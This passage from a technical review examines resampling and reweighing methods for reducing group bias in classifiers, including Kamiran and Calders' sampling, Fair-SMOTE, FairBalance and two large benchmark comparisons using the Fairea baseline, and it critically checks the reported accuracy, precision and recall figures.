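They also found that equal base rates in the training data did not produce equal rates of favourable predictions in the test data. Kamiran and Calders expected a classifier trained on discrimination-free data to make discrimination-free predictions, but this holds only approximately, as the remaining gap of 3.32 points indicated. How closely it holds depends partly on how easy the classes are to tell apart. González-Zelaya and colleagues generated artificial data sets with a single feature, in which 90% of one group and 10% of the other were positive. As the classes moved apart, resampling had less and less effect, and it had almost none once they hardly overlapped, because changing the ratio of positives to negatives can only affect cases where the evidence in the features is weak, and well-separated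 data has hardly any. Resampling worked again after they added random errors to the labels.

*Mitigating Algorithmic Bias Through Sampling*, by Heidarpour Shahrezaei, Loughran and Mc Daid, reports the widest test of the two sampling methods. They used ten data sets from areas such as finance, health care, education and criminal justice, which gave 15 combinations of data set and protected attribute. For each combination, they trained five kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to random forests, with 50 random seeds. Their versions of uniform and preferential sampling add synthetic records where Kamiran and Calders duplicate real ones, so the experiment tests the cell sizes and the choice of records but not the original procedures. They ranked ten options, including no treatment, with a statistical test that groups methods with similar results.

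| Rank out of ten | No treatment | Uniform | Preferential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Balanced accuracy | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Ratio of favourable rates | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Equality of error rates | 10 | 1 | 7 |

No treatment ranked first for accuracy and last on both measures of fairness. Preferential sampling was best at equalising the rates of favourable predictions, ranking first in 9 of the 15 combinations. It did poorly at equalising error rates, where uniform sampling was best.

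For race in the Adult data, logistic regression with no treatment gave the disadvantaged group favourable predictions at 0.41 times the rate of the other group. Uniform sampling raised the ratio to 0.73, and preferential sampling raised it to 1.21, past equality. The disadvantaged group's recall was 13 points below the other group's with no treatment, 2 points above it with uniform sampling, and 19 points above it with preferential sampling. When the groups have different base rates, a method that pushes hard towards equal rates of favourable predictions will produce higher recall in the group with the lower base rate.

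Accuracy was 82% in all three cases, which is not very surprising because the gap to be closed was only nine points. The ranks do not show how small some differences are. Preferential sampling ranked three places below uniform sampling for accuracy overall, but on this data set the two accuracies were equal to the nearest percentage point.

Heidarpour Shahrezaei and colleagues also tried a simpler change, adding synthetic records only to the disadvantaged group's positives and leaving the other three cells alone. The over-sampling that raised the number of suitable women from 50 to 175 in the earlier example did the same. Combined with preferential selection, this change tied with or beat the full four-cell version of preferential sampling on recall gaps in 67 of 75 comparisons. Accuracy was close, with the four-cell version winning 25 comparisons, losing 22 and tying 28. The four-cell version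 was better at equalising favourable rates. Kamiran and Calders's cell sizes keep the training set's size and overall share of positives the same as in the original data, but adding to one cell increases both, so a comparison with the original data no longer holds either fixed.

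## Fair-SMOTE: equal numbers in every combination of group and outcome

Kamiran and Calders resized the four group-outcome cells in a way that preserved the size of the training set and its overall share of positives. In *Bias in Machine Learning Software*, Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies (2021) instead made all four cells as large as the biggest one. Their method, Fair-SMOTE, fills the smaller cells with synthetic records and then deletes records that seem to reflect bias. They report that it narrows the gaps between groups and also raises recall and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. They conclude that "we do not have to compromise performance anymore to achieve fairness", a much stronger claim than that of Kamiran and Calders, who had accepted a small loss of accuracy.

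### From SMOTE to Fair-SMOTE

SMOTE places each synthetic record on the line between a real record, *x*, and a near neighbour in the same class, *x′*:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + r\,(x' - x)$$

Here *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose a high-earning woman is 40 and works 45 hours a week, and her neighbour is 46 and works 50 hours. If *r* is 0.5, the synthetic woman is 43 and works 47.5 hours. Plain SMOTE repeats this until the two classes are the same size, regardless of group membership.

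Fair-SMOTE picks a random record and its two nearest neighbours from the same combination of group and outcome, then builds a new record column by column. Text columns, such as occupation, take a value at random from the three records. Yes/no columns do the same with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise keep the first record's value. Numbers also change with a probability of 0.8, and a second setting controls how far they move. The pseudocode makes a separate random choice for each column, so a synthetic woman can have one real woman's occupation and another's education. This can weaken the associations between variables, which Chakraborty and colleagues say the procedure preserves by changing all the variables by the same amount. The effect is limited because the three records are close neighbours.

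*Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning* (Dablain, Krawczyk and Chawla, 2022) proposes a variant called Fair Oversampling, which balances the outcomes within each group but leaves the groups at different sizes. Applying the three methods to the cell counts of the whole Adult data set gives the following sizes, assuming SMOTE picks its starting records evenly from all high earners.

| Cell | Original | SMOTE | Fair Oversampling | Fair-SMOTE |
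|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income women | 1,769 | 5,624 | 14,423 | 22,732 |
| Low-income women | 14,423 | 14,423 | 14,423 | 22,732 |
| High-income men | 9,918 | 31,531 | 22,732 | 22,732 |
| Low-income men | 22,732 | 22,732 | 22,732 | 22,732 |
| Women's base rate | 11% | 28% | 50% | 50% |
| Men's base rate | 30% | 58% | 50% | 50% |

SMOTE widens the difference in base rates from 19 points to 30, because most of the high earners it oversamples are men. Chakraborty and colleagues found that it also widened the gaps in a classifier's predictions. With logistic regression on the Adult data, the parity gap between men and women grew from 21 to 33 points and the recall gap from 24 to 37. Fair-SMOTE eliminates the difference in base rates, but about 12 of every 13 high-earning women in the resulting training set are synthetic.

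### Deleting records by changing the protected attribute

The second step is based on situation testing, a legal technique in which investigators compare, for example, how an employer treats a man and a woman with nearly equal qualifications who apply for the same job. Chakraborty and colleagues train a logistic regression on the balanced data, predict the outcome for every record, then switch the protected attribute and predict again. If the prediction changes, they delete the record. On the original data, 11% of the Adult records failed this test for sex and 3% for race. The highest share was 19%, for age in a bank's marketing data.

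The Fair-SMOTE paper describes the deleted records as having biased labels, but the test uses only the model's prediction, not the recorded label. In a logistic regression, switching a person's sex multiplies the odds by the same number for everyone, so the prediction changes only for people near the decision boundary. The step therefore deletes borderline cases, whether or not their labels are wrong.

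Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, tested this step separately. Used alone, it made error rates slightly more equal between groups on only one of eight data sets. Adding it to Fair-SMOTE changed accuracy by at most two percentage points on seven of the data sets and lowered it from 68% to 61% on the eighth. Most of Fair-SMOTE's effect must therefore come from equalizing the number of examples in each combination of group and outcome.

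### What the cell sizes should do to predictions

By the argument about separate cut-offs, balancing a group's outcomes one to one acts like setting its cut-off at the group's base rate. On the Adult data, Fair-SMOTE should act like cut-offs of about 0.31 for men and 0.11 for women. These cut-offs are right if, compared with wrongly predicting a high income, missing a high earner is about twice as bad among men and about eight times as bad among women.

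Fair-SMOTE lowers the cut-off for both groups, whereas reweighing raises it for men. Fair-SMOTE should therefore produce many more positive predictions in both groups, with higher recall but lower precision and accuracy. Where the positive label is more common, balancing raises the cut-off, so recall should fall.

The two cut-offs can differ only if the features carry information about sex. Without that information, Fair-SMOTE would act like a single cut-off for everyone, near the overall base rate of 24%, and would treat men and women just as plain SMOTE does. The Adult data include sex, so this is not a serious problem there.

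A support vector machine separates the classes by the widest margin and does not estimate probabilities, so the argument applies to it only loosely. Random forests may respond less to resampling than logistic regression does, given Elkan's point that decision trees choose much the same splits whatever the class proportions. The synthetic records may also distort the pattern of features within a cell, an effect that changing the cut-off cannot reproduce.

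### Recall, precision, accuracy and F1

Chakraborty and colleagues split each data set into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this ten times. They changed only the training data. The table gives their median results, in per cent, for three of the data sets without and with Fair-SMOTE. COMPAS covers criminal defendants in Florida, and MEPS is a US survey of medical care, from which they predict how much care people use.

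| Data and protected attribute | Classifier | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | Logistic regression | 42 → 71 | 69 → 51 | 83 → 73 | 54 → 62 |
| | Random forest | 51 → 69 | 72 → 53 | 83 → 78 | 59 → 60 |
| | Support vector machine | 35 → 73 | 81 → 51 | 82 → 76 | 49 → 60 |
| Adult, race | Logistic regression | 42 → 70 | 69 → 51 | 81 → 72 | 52 → 62 |
| | Random forest | 53 → 73 | 70 → 52 | 83 → 80 | 60 → 61 |
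| | Support vector machine | 35 → 71 | 80 → 50 | 82 → 75 | 49 → 61 |
| COMPAS, sex | Logistic regression | 73 → 62 | 66 → 56 | 64 → 55 | 61 → 65 |
| | Random forest | 75 → 71 | 66 → 66 | 67 → 65 | 72 → 70 |
| | Support vector machine | 77 → 79 | 66 → 65 | 67 → 66 | 71 → 71 |
| COMPAS, race | Logistic regression | 69 → 62 | 65 → 56 | 64 → 55 | 68 → 66 |
| | Random forest | 75 → 66 | 66 → 67 | 66 → 65 | 70 → 67 |
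| | Support vector machine | 77 → 70 | 66 → 67 | 67 → 65 | 71 → 68 |
| MEPS, race | Logistic regression | 35 → 66 | 65 → 41 | 85 → 77 | 44 → 51 |
| | Random forest | 38 → 62 | 62 → 38 | 81 → 77 | 41 → 48 |
| | Support vector machine | 31 → 61 | 66 → 39 | 79 → 76 | 40 → 49 |

Accuracy fell in all 15 rows and precision in 12. On the Adult data, logistic regression had an accuracy of 73%, lower than the 76% from predicting a low income for everyone. Recall rose sharply on the Adult and MEPS data, where positives are rare, and mostly fell on COMPAS, where they are slightly more common than negatives. The direction of the change in recall is mostly consistent with a shift in the classifier's cut-off.

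Some of the COMPAS figures cannot be right. For logistic regression with sex as the protected attribute, Chakraborty and colleagues report an accuracy of 55%, a recall of 62% and a false-positive rate of 32%. Accuracy is a weighted average of recall and the share of negatives classified correctly, here 68%, so it must lie between 62% and 68%. The reported F1 of 65 is also too high, since a precision of 56% and a recall of 62% give 59. Yu and colleagues later measured an accuracy of 65% for the same combination, against 67% without treatment.

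For the remaining data sets, the results with logistic regression were as follows.

| Data and protected attribute | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, sex | 94 → 62 | 72 → 71 | 76 → 64 | 82 → 71 |
| Default Credit, sex | 25 → 58 | 70 → 39 | 78 → 68 | 34 → 44 |
| Heart Health, age | 72 → 66 | 74 → 69 | 72 → 68 | 74 → 66 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 73 → 76 | 76 → 72 | 77 → 72 | 77 → 74 |
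| Home Credit, sex | 31 → 33 | 28 → 31 | 86 → 75 | 29 → 32 |
| Student Performance, sex | 81 → 91 | 85 → 84 | 88 → 87 | 83 → 86 |
| MEPS, earlier survey, race | 36 → 68 | 68 → 41 | 85 → 77 | 45 → 53 |

The reversal is clearest in German Credit. About 70% of its applicants have good credit, so balancing raises the cut-off, and recall fell by 32 points. A higher cut-off should also raise precision. The reported recall and false-positive rate imply a precision of about 80%, but the table lists 71%.

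The claim of better performance therefore depends on recall and F1, and both can rise without any improvement in the model. F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of predicted and actual positives. Predicting "positive" for one more person, whose probability of being positive is *p*, adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 whenever *p* is more than half the current F1. The untreated logistic regression on the Adult data has an F1 of 0.54, so accepting more people with a probability above 0.27 would raise its F1, and the default cut-off of 0.5 is too high for this measure.

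Dablain and colleagues use balanced accuracy, the average of recall on the two classes. For a calibrated model, it too is highest when the cut-off equals the overall base rate. With a support vector machine on the Adult data, they report a balanced accuracy of 70.5% without treatment, 76.7% with reweighing, 79.4% with Fair Oversampling and 80.4% with SMOTE. But SMOTE was also by far the least fair. The average of the recall gap and the gap in false-positive rates was 31 points with SMOTE, compared with 19 without treatment and 4 with Fair Oversampling.

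Random under-sampling is a rough check on whether moving the cut-off would have achieved as much as Fair-SMOTE, since on average it only changes the odds. In Chakraborty and colleagues' test on the Adult data, logistic regression reached 74% recall, 48% precision and 76% accuracy after under-sampling, and 71%, 51% and 73% after Fair-SMOTE. The gap in recall between groups was 36 points with under-sampling and 2 with Fair-SMOTE. Discarding low earners at random was enough to raise recall, but narrowing the gap required treating the groups differently.

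Plain SMOTE raised a random forest's recall on the Adult data from 51% to 61%, while precision fell only from 72% to 71% and accuracy stayed at 83%. That is a smaller drop in precision than lowering the cut-off of a well-calibrated model from 0.5 should cause. Either the forest's probabilities were too low to begin with or the synthetic records helped it a little. Fair-SMOTE did not keep this advantage, and its precision was 53%.

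Fair-SMOTE predicts about as well as SMOTE and is much less biased. In 36 comparisons across data sets and classifiers, the two tied on accuracy 28 times and on recall 25 times, and Fair-SMOTE had the smaller recall gap 33 times. In later independent tests, Fair-SMOTE often lowered performance compared with no treatment.

### FairBalance: why the ratio within each group matters

Fair-SMOTE began with an intuition about what causes bias. Yu and colleagues, two of whom had worked on Fair-SMOTE, looked for a mathematical reason why balancing should help achieve equalised odds, which requires two groups to have the same recall and the same false-positive rate. They assumed that the labels are correct and that the model can fit each group independently.

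Training a logistic regression makes its weighted errors sum to zero. If this holds within each group, then

$$W_{+}\,(1-c_1) = W_{-}\,c_0$$

where *W*₊ and *W*₋ are the total weights of the group's positives and negatives, and *c*₁ and *c*₀ are the average probabilities that the model gives them. Suppose that *c*₁ is the same for men and women, and so is *c*₀, which is a smoothed version of equalised odds. Then the ratio of *W*₊ to *W*₋ must also be the same for both. A model trained on unweighted data with different base rates cannot meet this condition.

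The condition requires the same ratio in every group, but the ratio need not be one to one, so reweighing satisfies it too. A one-to-one ratio adds a partial guarantee, because *c*₁ and *c*₀ then sum to 1 in every group. But averages of 0.7 and 0.3 in one group and 0.6 and 0.4 in another would satisfy that guarantee without equalising the odds. The proof also concerns average probabilities, whereas decisions depend on how many people are above the cut-off.

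FairBalance applies the same idea by weighting records instead of creating synthetic ones. Each record's weight is the size of its group divided by the number of records with the same group and outcome. Yu and colleagues tested it with logistic regression on eight data sets, using 30 random splits of each into 70% training and 30% test data. The table gives median accuracy and AUC.

| Data | Accuracy: none | Reweighing | Fair-SMOTE | FairBalance | AUC: none | Fair-SMOTE | FairBalance |
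|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85% | 84% | 81% | 81% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| COMPAS | 67% | 67% | 65% | 66% | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Heart Health | 83% | 84% | 81% | 83% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Bank Marketing | 90% | 90% | 83% | 84% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| German Credit | 76% | 75% | 71% | 72% | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Default Credit | 81% | 81% | 68% | 69% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Students, Portuguese | 92% | 91% | 88% | 89% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
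| Students, mathematics | 91% | 91% | 90% | 91% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Fair-SMOTE lowered accuracy by up to 13 points but AUC by no more than 0.02. The models still ranked people almost as well as before and made different decisions about them, as one would expect if Fair-SMOTE mainly affects the cut-off. This evidence is indirect because Yu and colleagues did not compare Fair-SMOTE or FairBalance with an untreated model that used each group's base rate as its cut-off. Reweighing, which aims for the overall ratio of positives to negatives instead of one to one, lowered accuracy by at most one point. FairBalance matched or beat Fair-SMOTE on both measures in every row, so synthetic records seem to add nothing useful here.

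The weakness in the theory showed up on Default Credit, a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. FairBalance reduced the largest recall gap between groups from 8 points to 2 when Yu and colleagues calculated it from average probabilities, but increased it from 4 points to 17 when they calculated it from actual decisions. Reweighing reduced the gap in actual decisions to 1 point.

### When both the outcome and the group are rare

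Balancing can help most when positives are so scarce that a classifier ignores them. Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025) studied bank account fraud in *Fair for a few*. Fraud is the positive class, although it is the unfavourable outcome. Of the 900,000 training records, only 1.1% are fraudulent and 4.3% belong to customers aged 50 or over. The smallest combination of group and outcome, fraud by older customers, has 1,332 records.

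Without resampling, logistic regression, a random forest and a support vector machine were all 99% accurate but found almost no fraud. Making the age groups equal in size while leaving the fraud rate at 1.1% changed nothing, as expected when the ratio of positives to negatives within each group stays the same. Yalcin and colleagues then cut each of the four combinations of age group and outcome to 1,332 records, discarding more than 99% of the data, and recall rose to between 72% and 77%.

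Yalcin and colleagues report a precision of 77% to 82% for these models. But a classifier with 76% recall and 76% accuracy wrongly flags about a quarter of honest customers, so when 1.1% of customers are fraudulent, only about 3% of those it flags are fraudulent. The reported precision fits a test set that is half fraud, although they say that they left the test set unchanged.

Their own method searches for the best degree of balancing. It adjusts the groups' shares of the data, the share of fraud, the difference in fraud rates between the groups, and the cut-off. The score it uses combines the quality of the predictions with the ratio of the rates at which the two groups are flagged, which would ideally be 1. The table shows the results for random forests before and after the search, on larger test sets with realistic fraud rates.

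| Data | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Ratio of flagging rates after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank accounts | 33% → 17% | 0% → 22% | 99% → 98% | 0.58 |
| Vehicle insurance | 67% → 15% | 2% → 84% | 93% → 71% | 0.92 |
| Credit cards | 0% → 15% | 0% → 34% | 92% → 79% | 0.95 |

These classifiers are more useful than ones that find no fraud, but about five in six of the people they flag are innocent. The search also overcorrected on the bank data. The forest flags older customers 0.58 times as often as younger ones, although recorded fraud is over three times as common among the older customers.

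For logistic regression on the bank data, the settings selected by the search left the overall share of fraud at 1.1% and relied on the tuned cut-off. The model reached 16% precision and 19% recall, nearly the same as the forest, which was trained on data that were half fraud. Yalcin and colleagues did not tune the cut-off on completely untreated data, but this result suggests that much of the gain in recall did not depend on balancing the outcomes.

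### Narrower recall gaps and wider precision gaps

A positive prediction can be less reliable for one group than another even when their error rates are equal. With logistic regression on the Adult data, Fair-SMOTE brought men and women to nearly the same recall (71%) and false-positive rate (25%). Given base rates of 31% for men and 11% for women, precision would be about 56% for men and 26% for women. Chakraborty and colleagues do not report precision by sex, so their fairness measures cannot show this gap.

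Pukowski and Osmani (2025), in *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling*, measured a similar exchange between classes of images. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs with no protected groups and equal numbers in every class. A neural network still correctly identified 95% of the motorcycles in CIFAR-100 but only 51% of the boys, so equal numbers did not produce equal recall.

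They estimated each class's difficulty by how far the network's score for the correct label exceeded its highest score for any other label during training. They then removed the easiest images from easy classes and added images to hard ones. When they added the hardest images made by a generative model, the average recall gap between easy and hard classes fell from 4.3 to 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 and from 16.5 to 13.8 on CIFAR-100. The gaps in precision widened. Adding training images of boys, for example, leads the network to answer "boy" more often, both correctly and incorrectly, and the classes with low recall already tended to have low precision.

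Average recall and precision stayed about the same or rose slightly. Adding new images narrowed the recall gaps much more than duplicating images or using SMOTE. In a separate test on reduced versions of CIFAR-100, adding real photographs that Pukowski and Osmani had held back narrowed the recall gap by about 4 points.

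## Two large comparisons of mitigation methods

Kamiran and Calders and Chakraborty et al. tested their own methods. Chen et al. and Islam et al. each tested many researchers' methods in a single experiment, so we can compare changing the training data with changing the learning algorithm or the finished predictions. In both experiments, the control is the same classifier trained on all the untreated data, not on a random sample of matching size.

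### How often performance falls

Chen and colleagues tested 17 methods on eight tasks from five data sets. The methods came from 12 algorithms, three of which have several versions that aim at different fairness measures. The tasks were to predict income and reoffending (each once with sex and once with race as the protected attribute), credit risk (once with sex and once with age), subscription to a bank deposit (age) and use of medical care (race). The classifiers were logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and four small neural networks. One method could run on only six of the tasks, which left 938 combinations of method, task and classifier. They repeated each combination 50 times, with a new random split of the data each time.

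They scored every run on 11 performance measures. Six are precision, recall and F1 for each of the favourable and unfavourable classes. The others are accuracy and four measures that combine the two classes.

Performance fell by a statistically significant amount in 53% of combinations on average. The share ranged from 42% to 66% depending on the measure, and was highest for accuracy. The fall was also large in 42% of combinations on average.

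Chen and colleagues called a fall large if it was at least 0.8 times the spread of scores across the 50 runs. On the Adult data, a test set has about 13,600 people, and chance alone makes an accuracy of 85% vary by about 0.3 points from one test set to the next, so a fall of a quarter of a point can count as large. On the German credit data, with 300 people in a test set, a large fall is about two points. The 53% therefore covers detectable falls, including some that would not matter to anyone using the classifier.

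Reweighing harmed performance the least of the 17 methods. It lowered performance significantly in 27% of its combinations of task, classifier and measure, and by a large amount in 10%. Learning fair representations, which re-encodes every record to hide the group it belongs to, was the most harmful and caused large falls in 89% of combinations. Fair-SMOTE was also among the three methods that lowered performance most often, although its inventors had concluded that fairness no longer required a loss of performance.

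### Why accuracy, precision and recall give different orders

Chen and colleagues also ranked the 17 methods on each measure for each of the 56 pairings of task and classifier, then averaged the ranks. The best possible average is 1, and a method that does well on some tasks and badly on others averages about 9. The table shows seven of the methods. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall on the two classes.

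| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy | Parity gap | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | 4 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Disparate impact remover | 3 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Fairway | 2 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Fair-SMOTE | 9 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Optimised pre-processing | 10 | 12 | 8 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Learning fair representations | 14 | 16 | 9 | 16 | 2 | 3 |
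| Reject option, aimed at the recall gap | 11 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 11 | 7 |

The disparate impact remover shifts the values of each feature until the two groups have similar distributions. Optimised pre-processing alters features and labels together. Like Fair-SMOTE, Fairway deletes records whose predicted outcome changes when the protected attribute is switched. It then tunes the learning algorithm for performance and fairness at once. Reject option classification changes predictions rather than training data. Near the cut-off, it gives favourable outcomes to the disadvantaged group and unfavourable ones to the other.

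Across the 17 methods, average ranks range from 2 to 14 for accuracy and from 5 to 16 for precision, but only from 7 to 10 for recall. No method ranks consistently on recall, because most increase the number of favourable predictions on some data sets and reduce it on others. Half of the eight tasks come from the COMPAS and German credit data, where most labels are favourable. Balancing the labels there should raise the effective cut-off and lower recall, which probably explains why Fair-SMOTE ranks only tenth on the measure it was supposed to improve.

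The measures also changed much as they would if the classifier's cut-off had been moved. Chen and colleagues correlated the changes across the 938 combinations. The change in recall on the favourable class had a correlation of −0.89 with the change in recall on the unfavourable class, and this correlation was negative in all 56 pairings of task and classifier. Changes in precision and recall had a correlation of −0.57, while changes in recall and accuracy were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

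The reject option method ranks second on balanced accuracy but eleventh on accuracy because the two measures favour different cut-offs. The averages are also weighted towards neural networks, which make up four of the seven classifiers and differ only in the sizes of their layers.

### The Fairea baseline

Chen and colleagues used Fairea, a benchmark published in 2021, to judge whether a method narrowed the gap enough to justify its loss of accuracy. Fairea takes the untreated classifier and replaces a random 10% of its predictions with the majority class. It repeats this with 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, when everyone receives the same prediction and the parity and recall gaps are zero. The resulting classifiers form a line from the untreated classifier to the constant one. A method worth using ought to lose less performance than the classifiers on this line for the same reduction in the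 gap.

The line for accuracy and the parity gap is easy to derive. Let *a* be the accuracy of the untreated classifier, *b* the share of the majority class and *g* the parity gap. After overwriting a share *m* of predictions, the accuracy is (1 − *m*)*a* + *mb* and the gap is (1 − *m*)*g*, so

$$\text{accuracy lost}=\frac{a-b}{g}\times\text{gap removed}$$

For Kamiran and Calders's decision tree on the census data, *a* is 86.05%, *b* is 76.3% and *g* is 16.48 points. Preferential sampling removed 13.16 points of the gap and lowered the tree's accuracy by 1.75 points. Under Fairea, a loss of up to 7.8 points would count as a good trade for that reduction. By Kamiran and Calders's theorem, changing predictions at random within each group would lose at most 4.2 points. Fairea's limit is higher because it overwrites men's and women's predictions alike, and much of that overwriting doesn't narrow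 the gap. A method could therefore do worse than random changes within each group and still count as a good trade.

The line and the untreated classifier together define five regions. The last column shows how often reweighing landed in each.

| Region | Performance | Gap between groups | Reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Narrows | 27% |
| Good trade-off | Falls less than the line | Narrows | 50% |
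| Poor trade-off | Falls more than the line | Narrows | 11%, with the next row |
| Inverted trade-off | Rises | Widens | |
| Lose-lose | Falls | Widens | 12% |

Reweighing reached a win-win or a good trade-off in 77% of cases, more than any other method. Across all methods, 25% of cases were lose-lose. A version of calibrated equalised odds, which randomly changes some finished predictions to bring groups' error rates closer together, was lose-lose in 68% of cases.

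Some of these results are due to chance. Chen and colleagues counted every run as a case and compared it with the average of the untreated runs. An untreated classifier would beat that average in about half of its runs and have a narrower gap than average in about half. If the two outcomes are unrelated, about a quarter of untreated runs would count as win-wins and another quarter as lose-lose. The 27% of win-wins is therefore weak evidence that reweighing improves prediction. The low share of lose-lose cases is better evidence, because it is about half of what a method with no effect would produce.

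Chen and colleagues found the worst trade-offs on the bank marketing data and the best on COMPAS. They suggest that balanced data are easier to classify, but logistic regression is more accurate on the less balanced bank data (about 90%) than on COMPAS (67%). Another possible explanation, at least for accuracy, is how far the Fairea line drops. On the bank data, 87.3% of people belong to the majority class, so the line drops by less than three points. On COMPAS the majority share is 54.5%, and the line drops by about 12. A method that loses four points of accuracy can therefore never make a good trade on the bank data, but on COMPAS it does if it removes at least a third of the gap.

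Fairea can also score good trades by how far they beat the line. By this score, Fairway was best or tied for best in 30% of scenarios, the disparate impact remover in 27%, reweighing in 13% and Fair-SMOTE in 6%. Reweighing is rarely a bad choice, though it is seldom the best one for a particular task.

### Why reweighing does little harm

Chen and colleagues explain the result by noting that reweighing changes only the weights of the records, not their features or labels, and so adds no noise. They also suggest that it corrects an imbalance in the training data.

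Their own ranks do not fit the first explanation well. The disparate impact remover rewrites feature values and Fairway deletes records, yet both rank above reweighing on accuracy. Methods that adjust finished predictions do not change the training data, yet one of them, equalised odds post-processing, was among the three that lowered performance most often. Fairway and Fair-SMOTE share a deletion step, but Fairway ranks second on accuracy and Fair-SMOTE ninth. That step therefore cannot explain Fair-SMOTE's lower accuracy, which agrees with Yu and colleagues' separate test of it.

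The second explanation is true only in a limited sense. Reweighing gives both groups the same base rate but leaves the overall share of favourable labels unchanged.

That property suggests a better explanation. Because reweighing keeps the overall share the same, it moves the two groups' cut-offs in opposite directions, and on most data sets neither goes very far from 0.5. Fair-SMOTE moves each group's cut-off to that group's base rate. If so, how much a method harms performance depends on how many decisions it changes and how certain the classifier was about them, not on whether it changes features, labels or weights. This would also explain Fairway's good performance ranks. Fairway ranks tenth on both gaps, so it gives up little accuracy partly because it achieves less fairness. Chen and colleagues did not compare the methods with moving the cut-offs directly, so this explanation is an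 inference.

### Repairing the records

Islam and colleagues came to the subject from data management, where researchers have long studied how to make the fewest changes needed to repair a database that breaks a rule. They compared 13 approaches in 18 variants on the Adult, COMPAS and German credit data. Five of the approaches change the data before training.

| Approach | What it changes | Must new cases change too? |
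|---|---|---|
| Weighted resampling (Kamiran and Calders) | How often each record appears | No |
| Disparate impact remover | Feature values, one column at a time | Yes |
| Optimised pre-processing | Features and labels, as little as possible | Yes |
| Causal relabelling | Labels | No |
| Row repair | Inserts and deletes whole records | No |

The last two rest on a causal idea of fairness. Under parity, any link between sex and income counts as a distortion. A causal approach distinguishes the ways sex can affect income, for instance directly, through an employer's prejudice, or indirectly, through education and working hours. Causal relabelling needs a causal graph, a diagram showing which attributes influence others. One version changes labels until sex has no influence on them along any path, and the other removes only the direct influence.

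Row repair needs no graph, but someone must divide the attributes into admissible ones, which may carry an influence on the outcome, and inadmissible ones, which may not. Islam and colleagues treated race, sex and marital or relationship status as inadmissible and everything else as admissible. With *Y* for the label, *I* for the inadmissible attributes and *A* for the admissible ones, the repaired data must satisfy

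$$Y \perp I \mid A$$

which means that among people with the same admissible attributes, the label is independent of the inadmissible ones.

Suppose a degree is the only admissible attribute, and 100 job applicants have one. Of the 60 men, 30 are suitable, and of the 40 women, 10 are. The smallest repair takes 20 changes. Inserting 20 suitable women gives both sexes a base rate of 50%, and deleting 20 suitable men gives both a rate of 25%. A repair program then does the same for applicants without a degree. Row repair uses the same cells as Kamiran and Calders, but works separately within each level of qualification, so it doesn't remove a difference between men and women that comes entirely from qualifications.

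The two repairs make the same number of changes but should affect predictions in opposite ways. Inserting suitable women triples the odds that a model learns for women with a degree, which should lead to more favourable predictions, higher recall and lower precision. Deleting suitable men cuts the men's odds to a third, which should lead to fewer favourable predictions, lower recall and higher precision. The repairs are equally good under a rule that only minimises the number of changes, so the effect on precision and recall depends on which solution the program finds.

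The number of possible combinations of insertions and deletions grows rapidly with the number of attributes. Finding the smallest repair is also NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves all large cases quickly. Row repair therefore converts it into one of two standard problems that have good solvers. Islam and colleagues measured much longer running times for the causal approaches than for resampling or the disparate impact remover.

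### What the repairs cost

Islam and colleagues plot accuracy, precision, recall and F1 for every approach and describe the results in words. On the census data, optimised pre-processing, which also aims at parity, lost a lot of accuracy, as weighted resampling did. Changing the data reduced accuracy about as much as changing the learning algorithm. Changes in precision, recall and F1 followed no clear pattern, as in Chen and colleagues' rankings, where the same method could raise recall on one task and lower it on another.

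Row repair and causal relabelling improved the causal measure of fairness on all three data sets. The approaches that ignore causes often made it worse, particularly the part that measures the direct influence of the protected attribute. Resampling may have the same side effect. If much of the difference in recorded incomes comes from differences in education and working hours, resampling men and women to equal base rates gives women better odds of a high recorded income than men with the same education and hours.

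The choice of classifier mattered in both comparisons. Islam and colleagues tested every approach that needs a separate classifier with five classifiers on the census data, including logistic regression and a neural network. The balance between performance and fairness varied noticeably with the classifier for approaches that change the data, but hardly at all for those that adjust finished predictions. The researchers had tuned each classifier for the untreated data, and they advise tuning it again on the repaired data. Chen and colleagues found good trade-offs in 39% of cases with logistic regression and 27% with random forests.

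Islam and colleagues found that, for most approaches, the size of the training set made no significant difference to accuracy or fairness. If a classifier does nearly as well with fewer records, then the missing control, a classifier trained on a random sample the size of the repaired set, would score about the same as one trained on all the data. Most of the loss would then have to come from the changed make-up of the training data.

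Errors in the data reduced accuracy more. Islam and colleagues corrupted the COMPAS training records of 50% of the African-American defendants and 10% of the others, for example by swapping the number of prior convictions with age. Most approaches that change the data or the algorithm lost 5% to 10% of their accuracy. Weighted resampling lost only another 2% to 4%, but its accuracy had already dropped sharply on the clean COMPAS data.

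That large drop in accuracy is hard to reconcile with the results of Yu and colleagues, who measured the same 67% accuracy on COMPAS with and without reweighing. Two differences in design may be responsible. Islam and colleagues describe a method that draws records at random in proportion to their weights, which leaves some out, while Yu and colleagues weighted every record. Islam and colleagues also used a version of COMPAS with only three features besides race. With so few features, many defendants share the same predicted probability, so a small shift in one group's cut-off can change the predictions for many people at once.

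### Fewer records or different proportions

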